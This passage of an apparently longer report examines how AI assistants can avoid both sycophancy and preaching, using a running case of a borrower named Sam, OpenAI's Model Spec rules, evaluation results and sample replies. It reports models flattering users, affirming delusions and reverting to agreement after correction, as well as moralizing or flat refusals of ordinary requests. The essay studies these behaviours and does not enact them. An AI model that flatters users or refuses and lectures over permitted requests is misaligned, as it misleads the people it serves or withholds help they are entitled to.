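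However, average anger was low for all three chatbots. Some polite messages also included a reason, such as a healthier diet, while the blunt ones contained only orders, so tone may not explain the whole difference. The plans were imaginary, and nobody checked what anyone ate. The blunt chatbot also lacked some features of a lecture, such as questioning people's motives.

Cox and colleagues review earlier research on machines, which has mixed results. In one study of dietary advice, commanding language provoked more reactance as plain text than from a robot with human-like gestures. In a study of advice on sustainability, a more human-like machine provoked more reactance. Impolite exercise robots made people work out harder.

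Users also meet a chatbot's disapproval when it refuses a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people innocent or harmful motives for requests, then had them rate the replies. People disliked flat refusals most. They disliked refusals with an explanation somewhat less, so giving a reason isn't itself what annoys them. They were least bothered by replies that gave general information without the specifics, and these replies had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

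An assistant shouldn't copy that last approach too closely. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague. If an assistant gave Sam a deliberately weak list of reasons while seeming to help, it would be deceiving Sam too. Participants also liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was harmful, so their ratings aren't enough to determine what an assistant should do.

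Newer models often explain refusals in moral terms. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models justified 70% of their refusals by citing the harm or wrongness of the request, and only 6% by citing their developers' rules. In early 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, they apologized in no more than 4%.

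Even among refusals about suicide or self-harm, about 40% described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Some expressions of concern also contained a judgment. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, one model recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues warn that users may feel shamed or provoked, but they didn't test this. A moral reason is also more appropriate for refusing a request about stabbing someone than for one about a late repayment.

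None of these studies compared a lecture with a plain reply for someone trying to justify their own conduct. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people with overdue loans one of the two kinds of reply above and checking a month later who had paid. An AI can avoid lecturing and still tell people they are wrong, and there is some evidence that criticism from an AI can work. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who imagined being in the wrong were more likely to apologize after a critical reply than after an approving one.

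### When the complaint is a defense

People who complain about preaching are sometimes avoiding an unwelcome truth. If Sam can dismiss any mention of the holiday as a lecture, a rule against lecturing becomes another way for Sam to keep believing the gift theory.

Minson and Monin's research gives some support to this worry. In a follow-up survey, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, on a scale where 0 is average and −3 is extremely immoral. Vegetarians rated them at −0.33, which shows some disapproval but much less than meat-eaters imagined. Sam could similarly hear an accusation in a neutral sentence about the car.

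Complaints about lecturing, like flags for self-deception, could often be wrong even if people are fairly good at recognizing lectures. Suppose 10 of every 100 replies about personal conduct are lectures, and users complain about half of these and a tenth of the rest. Only 5 of their 14 complaints would be correct. This is one reason a developer shouldn't simply train an assistant to avoid whatever users call preachy, since it might learn to stop mentioning inconvenient facts.

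For this reason, the definition depends on the request and the reply, not on how the user feels about the reply. Anyone with the transcript can check whether Sam asked for an opinion, whether the reply judged Sam or the reasons for waiting, whether it assumed something bad about Sam without grounds, and whether it helped. A sentence is probably not a lecture if it would still be useful to an honest, well-informed person making the same request.

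An assistant can be right and still be lecturing. If Sam complains about the first reply above, he is correct, even if he is also deceiving himself about the loan. If he complains about the second, the assistant can apologize for any unintended harshness, but it shouldn't take back the point about the car repair, because his objection doesn't change what the sister lent the money for.

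## Rules against flattery and rules against preaching in model specifications

OpenAI tells its models not to flatter people or preach to them. An assistant can usually follow both rules easily. It gets harder when someone is making excuses, because mentioning the excuses can come across as preaching and ignoring them can amount to flattery.

OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules against both flattery and preaching. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the Spec to be zero to three months ahead of its current models. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a case where a model fell short of an existing rule.

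### Which rules a user can switch off

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override root rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and crime. Only OpenAI can override system rules, and companies that build products on its models can override developer rules. The two lowest ranks matter most for Sam. A user can override a *user-level* rule, but only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a *guideline*, so someone who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is fine.

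OpenAI sets as many rules as it can at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. But it puts honesty and objectivity at the user level, because it doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". If Sam sounds hopeful that the sister is overreacting, the assistant should answer as it would answer anyone else, but it can give only one side if Sam explicitly asks for that. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI kept this distinction in its October 2026 revision. A model can take a particular perspective when someone asks for it, but shouldn't adopt one because it thinks the person wants to hear it.

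### The October 2025 version

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls for the assistant to be a "trusted and firm sounding board" that will respectfully disagree with users and challenge their thinking. By default, the assistant must not lie, either by making statements it knows are untrue or by deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the ...".

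Another rule forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". An assistant would be steering if it decided Sam ought to repay the money this month and chose its facts to bring that about. Choosing facts to keep Sam happy is arguably steering too, though pleasing the user is an unusual kind of agenda.

The assistant should still argue one side when someone asks it to. In one example, a user wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three stories. The approved reply makes the argument without a rebuttal, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

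OpenAI also marks several moralizing replies as violations:

- A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and the assistant lists ethical reasons to adopt. OpenAI comments that an "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people who have good reasons to choose a breeder.
- A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the assistant brings up the country's unfinished work on justice. The approved reply begins with "Absolutely!"
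- A user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant starts with ethical questions about the business.

Most people see nothing wrong with buying a dog or celebrating a national holiday, so the first two examples show only that an assistant shouldn't invent a moral problem. But Sam has done something that the sister can fairly complain about. The tobacco example is closer to Sam's case, because many people object to selling cigarettes, and OpenAI still doesn't want the assistant to raise the objection first.

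OpenAI sometimes tells its assistant to avoid both flattery and preaching in the same situation. When users discuss their mental health, the assistant should refrain from any judgment, but it should also avoid "unrealistic reassurances" and treating harmful behavior as normal. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier OpenAI announcement, described helping people make their own best decisions as a "careful balance" that includes not steering them.

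### The October 2026 version

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth version on October 29, 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the previous one, OpenAI reorganized the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and acting with care.

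The part on human agency is the most relevant to preaching. A model should strengthen people's ability to understand their situation, make decisions and act. If a user wants to learn a skill but asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose. But it shouldn't answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture.

OpenAI asks models, under the heading of care, to consider the people in a task as well as the user. Sam's sister is one of those people, so an assistant would have a reason to mention her interests even if Sam didn't.

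Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes the conflict almost directly. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't fully anticipate, where its abilities matter most, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It can raise these points, for example with someone who may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make.

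This is close to reflective endorsement, with a safeguard against the paternalism Berlin warned about. An assistant can mention the holiday because Sam might want to take it into account, but it can't withhold the reasons for waiting. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people that they are being idiots, then let them go ahead.

In one new example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI marks both placing the order without comment and refusing it as violations. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

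OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules, including "be warm" and "love humanity". Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. He has a point in Sam's case. A friend who cares about Sam has a reason both to mention the holiday and to do it kindly. An assistant that has the two prohibitions but no such motive might settle for a bland reply that violates neither.

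Overall, however, Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples should still be a fair guide to what OpenAI means by honesty and moralizing.

### Anthropic's emphasis on character

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the October update widened the difference. A person of good character knows roughly when a friend needs to hear something and when the friend has heard it often enough, without looking up whether the rule against flattery outranks the rule against preaching. A model that could learn this might handle situations that no list of rules covers.

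The drawback is that outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a particular reply was a mistake. OpenAI argues that public rules help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". It also thinks that intelligence alone can't settle disputes about values, so even very capable models will need explicit guidance. But OpenAI emphasized when it announced the new Spec that models also need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, so the two companies' approaches may differ less in practice than on paper.

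Anthropic faces the same conflict. A reply that told Sam to be ashamed of the holiday could meet all the criteria in Anthropic's classifier for sycophancy in personal guidance, so the improvement the company measured in Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't show whether that model also lectured people more.

### How the rules apply to Sam's requests

In request (a), Sam asks for reasons why repayment can wait. OpenAI allows the assistant to argue one side, so it may give him those reasons, and the tobacco example suggests that it shouldn't start with the ethics of borrowing.

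The rule against lying by omission protects Sam less than it seems to. If Sam has mentioned the car repair, an assistant that doesn't repeat it isn't withholding information. The rule is meant for people who lack a fact, but people who deceive themselves often have the fact and avoid using it. The "firm sounding board" passage covers this case better, because an assistant can challenge Sam's thinking without telling Sam anything new.

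Request (b) is for evidence that families usually treat such loans as gifts. Here the assistant probably does have information that Sam lacks, because it may have passed over many families who insisted on repayment. The rule on omission favors mentioning those families, but the permission to argue one side favors leaving them out.

OpenAI evidently expects less one-sidedness where a one-sided answer could do serious harm, though its examples don't show exactly where the line is. The approved argument for low buildings includes no objections. But when a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply also mentions the millions of deaths his regime caused. When a user says newscasters are reading their thoughts, which is becoming stressful, and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them, the approved reply gives no reasons and suggests talking to a clinician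 or someone the user trusts.

Sam's request is closer to the buildings example than to the newscasters example. The assistant could follow both rules by giving Sam the stories and saying that it chose them because they fit. That statement is about the evidence, so Sam would have little reason to call it preaching.

Request (c) asks whether the sister is overreacting. Criticism that Sam has asked for isn't preaching, so a frank "no" should be acceptable. One of OpenAI's examples seems to point the other way. When a user who is unsure about a boyfriend asks "Should I break up with him?", OpenAI marks a plain yes as a violation because it answers the question for the user. But that user is making a decision about their own life, while Sam is asking about something that has already happened and can still decide what to do after hearing the answer.

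An assistant might try to avoid both flattery and preaching by telling Sam that both siblings' feelings are understandable. This would satisfy the rule against preaching, but it might still flatter Sam, because people often take a neutral reply as approval. Someone who asks "Is she overreacting?" and isn't told no may well conclude that she is.

### Content and manner

One way to reconcile the rules is to apply the rule against flattery to what an assistant says and the rule against preaching to how it says it. The assistant would then always mention the holiday, but without a sermon. OpenAI's comment about a moralistic *tone* in the dog example fits this reading. So does the difference between a reply that tells Sam to be honest and one that explains why the sister may not accept a delay.

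This works for most of what Sam asks, but it fails for the tobacco plan. The reply there is polite and still violates the rule, because it brings up ethics at all before giving the user a plan. The rule against preaching therefore limits content as well as manner.

The two rules can conflict when a request leaves no natural place for an unwelcome fact. Suppose Sam mentions spending half of the car money on a holiday, then asks for help writing a diary entry about the night Sam finally stood up to a controlling sister. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells models to help with creative work without trying to impose an objective point of view. But a diary is also a record, and like Ike, who planted a false entry in his own diary, Sam may reread it in a year and believe it.

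If the assistant writes the entry without comment, it may help Sam maintain a false story that the assistant had reason to doubt. If it points out that the holiday is missing, it offers criticism Sam didn't ask for, which careful wording can only soften.

In this case the rules do conflict, though usually only slightly. The assistant could write the entry and then ask whether Sam wants to include how the quarrel started. Sam didn't request that question, but it doesn't accuse Sam of anything or replace the help, so it isn't a lecture as defined earlier.

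The conflict grows when Sam repeats the request. If Sam ignores the question and asks for a second and third entry, an assistant that raises the holiday each time will sound like a scold by the third. Raising it once and then dropping it at least gives Sam a chance to think about it.

### Rank and user instructions

OpenAI's ranking of rules could in principle settle conflicts between honesty and the rule against preaching. Honesty is a user-level rule, so it would take priority if the rule against preaching were only a guideline.

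In the 2025 version, however, the dog and Independence Day examples illustrate the rule about taking an objective point of view, which is also a user-level rule. The ranking only resolves conflicts between rules of different ranks, so it doesn't resolve this one. OpenAI tells models to default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. Applying that default here wouldn't help Sam, because saying nothing about the holiday is one of the two mistakes the assistant is trying to avoid.

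Sam could instead settle the matter with an explicit instruction. If Sam writes, "Give me only the reasons for waiting, I know the other side", the assistant can reasonably comply, since Sam knows the list will be one-sided.

But people who are protecting a belief have the strongest motive to give such instructions. "Don't lecture me, just be on my side" could come from someone who has already heard the sister's view from four relatives, or from Sam at two in the morning, trying not to think about her. OpenAI's ranking treats both requests the same way, and it probably couldn't be written to separate them.

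Sam also asked only for one-sided reasons, not to be misled about how strong they are. If Sam reads the list and writes "So I'm in the right, then", the earlier instruction doesn't clearly apply to this new question. OpenAI's requirement that users override honesty explicitly helps here, because Sam would have to write something like "Tell me I'm right even if you don't think so", and few people could write that and still find the answer reassuring.

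A user's instructions can also conflict. Suppose Sam wrote in March, "Tell me when I'm making excuses", and tonight writes, "Just give me reasons to wait." Under the 2025 rules, a later instruction generally replaces a conflicting earlier one of the same rank, which would favor tonight's request. The lava cake example suggests that the assistant could do better by mentioning the March request and asking whether it still applies. Sam would then choose between the two wishes, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess which is the real one. This requires the assistant to have stored the earlier request, and most people have never made one.

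### Examples that are too easy

Mowshowitz calls the obvious answers in many of the new examples "overdetermined", meaning that several considerations support the same reply. A model can't learn from such an example which consideration should take priority when they conflict.

The lava cake example is open to this criticism. The user has said what they want help with, a dessert does little harm, and asking takes a few seconds. Whether a model prioritizes honesty, autonomy or the user's health, it will probably ask. The examples of moralizing have a similar weakness, since a lecture about Independence Day is annoying on almost any view of what assistants are for.

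The man who dreads his check-up would be a more useful example, because he has a legitimate request, shows a sign of self-deception, and there is no earlier instruction about frankness. He asks for help writing a message to cancel the appointment, saying work is busy, and mentions that his father had the disease the doctor wants to test for. The assistant could just write the message, write it and add that his family history is a reason to rebook soon, or ask him what he is afraid of before writing anything.

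The second reply seems best because the risk is serious and he may have underestimated it. But reasonable people could disagree, especially if he had mentioned his father only in passing months ago. If OpenAI published its verdict on a case like this, with its reasons, models and readers would learn more about how it weighs honesty against restraint. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, so people could raise such cases.

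### Why an overall score can hide the trade-off

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that OpenAI uses to test how well its models follow the Spec. The prompts cover 225 points in the March 2026 rules. Each is a short conversation with a note on what a compliant reply would look like. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

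| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

All of these models are now old. GPT-5 and later models did better than GPT-4o, though Guo and Wolfe note that some improvement was expected because the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. With 596 prompts, a score near 87% has a margin of error of almost three points either way if we treat the prompts as a random sample. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could therefore easily be due to chance.

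These totals can't show whether OpenAI reduced flattery at the cost of more preaching. Fewer than three prompts test each point on average. Suppose three prompts test for flattery and three for preaching. If a new model passed the three flattery prompts that its predecessor failed, but failed the three preaching prompts that its predecessor passed, its overall score would stay the same. If it failed the preaching prompts without improving on flattery, its score would fall by only half a percentage point.

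Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. They recommend comparing models on each section of the Spec. That wouldn't solve this problem, because the Spec of that period put both the rules on honesty and the examples of moralistic answers under the heading "Seek the truth together". In that section's score, a gain on one could still offset a loss on the other.

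The grading method has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Each prompt has a note directing the grader to one point in the Spec. When that point is flattery, the grader could still mark down a reply that avoids flattery by lecturing, since it also has the whole Spec, but the note directs it to flattery. The pass mark also doesn't show how serious a failure was, since a slightly preachy reply graded 5 and a grossly flattering one graded 1 both fail.

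Most of the prompts are also simple, everyday scenarios, and Guo and Wolfe plan to test longer conversations. A short test would miss an assistant that might give Sam a frank first answer, then give in or start lecturing when Sam objects for the third time.

OpenAI could measure the trade-off by grading every reply to a personal question for both flattery and preaching, and publishing both rates. It could also give each model two versions of the same story, one in which Sam has lost a job and intends to repay the sister, and one in which Sam is making excuses. A model that became blunter in both cases would flatter less but preach more, while one that had learned to tell the cases apart could do less of both.

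## Ways to decline the role and still help

An assistant can usually stay out of the accomplice role by changing how it does a task, without refusing it or lecturing the user. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this on people and others only on models. They did not recruit people who, like Sam, wanted to feel better about how they had treated someone.

### Labeling one side as one side

The simplest technique is to give Sam the list and say that it covers only one side. This adds one sentence and doesn't bother a debater, who already knows the list is one-sided.

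A better label explains how the assistant chose the items. From "I picked these because they ended as gifts," Sam can tell that the stories don't show what families usually do. From "I read twenty accounts, and these are the five that ended as gifts," he also gets some idea of what is usual.

The evidence for labels is indirect and not very encouraging. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, ChatGPT's answers moved people toward the side they had asked about even though the answers mentioned the other side. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a warning worked well only for a user who reasoned perfectly. Nobody seems to have given people the same list with and without a label. A label will probably fail if every answer carries the same one, because people will stop reading it. It also does nothing for the sister if Sam pastes the list into a message to her without the label.

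### Answering the neutral question

If Sam writes "My sister is overreacting", the assistant can answer as if Sam had asked how reasonable her reaction is. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of this. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each question into ten assertions, ranging from plain statements to "I am convinced that...". They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models then graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

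Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to assertions scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale, and the more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the replies were.

The researchers then tried several ways of handling assertions. Their statistical model gives each method a coefficient, and the difference between two coefficients shows how much the odds of a more sycophantic reply change. For example, telling the AI not to be sycophantic lowered the coefficient from 1.13 to 0.51, which cuts the odds by about 46% (e^−0.62 ≈ 0.54).

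| How the model handled an assertion | Coefficient | Odds of a more sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answered it directly | 1.13 | (baseline) |
| Was told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 46% lower |
| Rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 | 62% lower |
| Answered a question that a separate model had written from it | −0.55 | 81% lower |

Using a separate model may work best because the model that answers sees only the question.

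These scores may exaggerate the benefit. Much of the grading measured agreement with the user, and a bare question gives a model no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no clear answers, so the study couldn't test whether the replies became more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found that randomly chosen examples worked best for people in its number-rule experiment, which is some evidence that neutral information helps.

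The assistant should still answer the question Sam asked, since a user may feel ignored if it answers a different one. But Sam may want a neutral answer more than the assistant's training would suggest. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) asked models what they assumed about users in situations like Sam's, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in their answers. Yet people expected more objective and informative answers from an AI than from another person. People don't always enjoy what they expect, however, and Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed the validating chatbot more.

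### Giving the absent person's view

The sister can't join the conversation, but the assistant can suggest what she might say. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the approving chatbot rarely did this.

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe an incident at work that had made them angry, then discuss it with GPT-4o for at least five rounds. In every version, the chatbot tried to help them see the incident differently, for example by suggesting that a colleague might have personal problems. Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so some of the drop may have come from writing about the incident or from the passing of time. The study also didn't measure whether people understood the colleague any better.

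The main drawback is that the assistant has to guess. Li and Shih's chatbot could suggest excuses for colleagues it knew nothing about, and those excuses may calm someone down without being true. Such an excuse could be dangerous for the woman whose husband has taken her bank card. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026), which tested ways to reduce sycophancy in models, treats "false balance" as a form of sycophancy. A reply shows false balance when it brings in irrelevant exceptions to make a wrong claim look partly right.

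It is safer for the assistant to rely on facts the user has supplied. Sam has said what the money was for, so the assistant can say with little guesswork that the sister may feel misled. If the assistant asks Sam what the sister would say, Sam's answer might caricature her, but it could still mention the holiday.

### Asking what would change the user's mind

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Asking people to be objective and unbiased didn't stop them from favoring the evidence they agreed with. It helped much more to have them "consider the opposite" by asking, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

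The more specific instruction probably worked better because people usually think they are being fair even when they are biased. An assistant can ask Sam an equally specific question, such as whether these reasons for waiting would be good enough if the sister owed Sam the money.

The assistant can also ask what would change Sam's mind, preferably before Sam looks at the evidence. If Sam says a written promise to repay would settle the matter, and then finds one in the old messages, it will be harder to dismiss the promise as a formality. Leung and Urminsky's participants benefited from a related exercise, imagining that they had searched for the opposite term. But nobody seems to have tested having an assistant ask what would change a person's mind. The question fails if Sam answers "nothing" or names evidence that could never turn up.

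**Motivational interviewing** is a counseling method built on questions. Counselors use open questions, affirmations, reflections (restating what the client has said) and summaries to draw out a client's own reasons for change. Many studies have tested it on people, but most of the evidence is weak. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) examined 104 reviews and rated the evidence as low or very low quality in 128 of 155 comparisons. In 11 comparisons, it found moderate-quality evidence of small benefits, mainly lasting less than six months, for outcomes such as drinking less and exercising more.

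The results also depend on the problem. *Systematic review of reviews of intervention components associated with increased effectiveness* reports that motivational interviewing reduced body mass index by 0.72 units more than traditional advice did, or about 2 kilograms for someone 1.70 meters tall. *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* found an average effect on motivation to change of close to zero (0.03 standard deviations), though only three studies had comparable scores. An assistant therefore has a reason to try questions before advice, but no reason to expect much from one question about a loan.

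A chatbot that questions people's beliefs can apparently reduce distress. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot or to surveys alone. The chatbot asked about the breakup, looked for a painful belief such as "I'll never find love again", explored the evidence for and against it, and then asked "what if" questions. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

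About a third of the participants didn't complete the one-week survey. The comparison group had no conversation, so a chatbot that just listened might have done as well. The chatbot's design is still useful to developers. Menzel and colleagues explain that a model told to validate and challenge someone in the same prompt tends to only validate. They therefore gave the chatbot instructions for one phase at a time and had a separate process check whether it had challenged the belief.

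### Acknowledging the feeling without endorsing the verdict

An assistant can tell Sam "That sounds painful" without having heard from Sam's sister, because that is only about Sam's feelings. "You have every right to be angry" also takes Sam's side.

Li and Shih tested whether acknowledgment helps. Half of their participants talked to a version of the chatbot that also named their emotion, accepted it as legitimate and claimed to share it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The table shows how far anger fell on the seven-point scale.

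| What participants believed | New perspective only | New perspective with validation |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| They were talking to a human | 1.24 | 1.49 |

When people knew they were talking to an AI, validation added 0.26 points, a small effect of about 0.19 standard deviations. Validation didn't appear to make the AI seem less objective, but it did make people feel more attached to the AI. The study didn't test whether it also made them more certain that they had been in the right.

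An assistant shouldn't copy the whole technique. The researchers' instructions included lines such as "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well", which claim a feeling the assistant may not have. Acknowledgment can also obscure the correction that follows. *The Silicon Mirror* counts a reply as sycophantic if it opens with such strong affirmation that someone looking for confirmation would feel validated. One short sentence acknowledging the person's feeling is less likely to have this effect than a paragraph.

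Warmth is even riskier when a user has lost touch with reality. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six models and scored safety and empathy separately, because a reply can sound supportive and still be unsafe.

**Self-affirmation** is another way to make unwelcome information easier to accept. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* explains the theory that people resist such information because it threatens their view of themselves as sensible and competent. In a typical experiment, some people write about a value that matters to them while others do an unrelated task, and then both groups read about a health risk. Harris, Epton and colleagues combined 144 tests in *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change* and found small but reliable benefits. However, in *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), larger effects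 on intentions didn't predict larger effects on behavior.

Self-affirmation would be hard for an assistant to use well. According to *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, it doesn't reduce the threat if the value affirmed matters less to the person than the one under threat. Praising Sam's cooking is therefore unlikely to help with a question about being a good sibling. Praising Sam as a sibling is more relevant, but it could easily turn into the flattery Sam was hoping for. An assistant could mention something true and specific that Sam had told it, such as having driven the sister to her hospital appointments. It shouldn't invent a compliment to soften the news.

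### Raising a doubt once

An assistant can mention the holiday in a single sentence, then help with whatever Sam decides. This leaves the decision to Sam and does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, as it often will be. But Sam may skim past the sentence.

An assistant can stop raising a doubt without retracting it, but models seem to have trouble doing this. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested several models with simulated users who made delusional claims. When told partway through to be honest, a model pushed back clearly, but within a few turns it went back to affirming the claims. The same models criticized those claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this. The samples were small, and most of the tests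 used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's retraining results suggest that models can learn to hold a position better.

Suppose Sam says, "I've decided to wait until spring. Help me tell her." The assistant should write the message without repeating its doubt, but it shouldn't call the money a gift or tell Sam the decision is fair. It should raise the doubt again if Sam asks for another verdict or mentions a new fact, such as the sister falling behind on her rent. A serious danger also justifies a second mention. If the man who canceled his check-up later describes chest pains, the assistant should speak up even though it has already brought up his health.

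### Three replies to Sam

Suppose Sam has told the assistant about the car repair, the holiday and the sister's remark that there was no hurry. In request (a), Sam asks for reasons why repayment can wait. The assistant could reply:

> Here are the reasons for waiting. Paying back 4,000 dollars now could leave you short for rent, and your sister said there was no hurry. A monthly amount you can keep up may suit her better than a lump sum you then have to borrow back. I've left out the reasons against, but the main one is that she lent you the money for a car repair and you spent half of it on a holiday. She may accept a delay more easily if you suggest a date for the first payment. I can draft that message if you'd like.

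The assistant begins by telling Sam what kind of list this is. It uses "could" in the sentence about rent because it hasn't seen Sam's finances, and Sam can check whether the sentence is true. The point about monthly payments is a reason to wait that also considers the sister's interests. The assistant then labels the list as one-sided and gives the most important fact on the other side. It gives only one because Sam didn't ask for a full list of objections. Suggesting a date helps Sam get the delay, and offering to draft a message leaves the decision to Sam. Someone who had lost a job could use all of this.

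Request (b) is for evidence that families usually treat such loans as gifts. Suppose the assistant can search the web and finds the following, with counts invented for this example:

> I read the first twenty accounts I found of family loans like yours that included the outcome. In five of them the lender forgave the loan, usually because the borrower had lost a job or fallen ill. In the other fifteen the lender expected the money back. People may be more likely to write about loans that caused a fight, so I wouldn't treat one in four as the true rate. You'll learn more from the messages your sister sent when she lent you the money than from any of these accounts, so I suggest rereading all of them before you talk to her.

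The assistant opens by explaining how it searched, so Sam knows that it didn't just look for gifts. It then gives the five cases with their circumstances, so Sam can see whether they resemble this loan. Sam needs the fifteen other cases to interpret the five. The warning about who writes such accounts applies to both groups, so it doesn't favor the sister. The last two sentences direct Sam to better evidence that the assistant didn't select. They include "all of them" because Sam might otherwise stop at the message about there being no hurry.

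The reply leaves out Dezső and Loewenstein's finding that borrowers remember loans in ways that favor themselves. The finding is relevant to Sam's memory but doesn't show what families usually do, and here it would sound like an accusation.

In request (c), Sam asks whether the sister is overreacting:

> It must hurt to have your sister this angry with you. I've only heard your side, but I don't think she's overreacting. She lent you money for a car repair and then found out that half of it went on a holiday, so she may feel misled as well as worried about the money. I'd see it differently if she had told you to spend it however you liked. Did she say anything like that?

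In the first sentence, the assistant only acknowledges the feeling. The verdict comes next because Sam asked for one, and a vague answer might sound like approval. The sentence about the repair gives the reason for the verdict and the sister's likely view, with "may" marking the guess. The assistant then admits that it has heard only one side and says what would change its mind, which is fairer than asking only Sam to do so. The closing question lets Sam supply that fact, though Sam could make it up and the assistant would have no way to tell.

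The assistant should keep its view if Sam answers "You don't know what she's like", which adds nothing new about the money, but change its mind if Sam answers that she helped choose the holiday and said to use the loan for it.

### Reflexive disagreement

Developers could also tell assistants to agree less. Lee mentions a Georgia Tech simulation, publicized in October 2026, in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. That is a large improvement for one instruction, but the conversations were simulated. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that several earlier tests of chatbots' handling of delusions also used no data from real users. The figure also doesn't show whether the models became more likely to dispute things that were true.

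An assistant that disagrees with everyone is as uninformative as one that agrees with everyone. In an earlier example, an assistant that hadn't heard about the holiday agreed with Sam 90% of the time if the sister was overreacting and 85% of the time if she wasn't. Suppose a developer makes the assistant sound tougher by halving both rates, to 45% and 42.5%. Their ratio stays the same, so agreement is still almost no evidence that the sister was overreacting. Disagreement becomes weaker evidence that she wasn't. It used to happen 10% of the time if she was overreacting and 15% if she wasn't, so it should have lowered Sam's confidence from 30% to about 22%. Now it happens 55% and 57.5% of the time, so it should lower Sam's confidence only to about 29%.

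There is evidence that crude fixes for sycophancy can make models worse at accepting valid corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models became much less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. The title of another paper, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), states the same concern.

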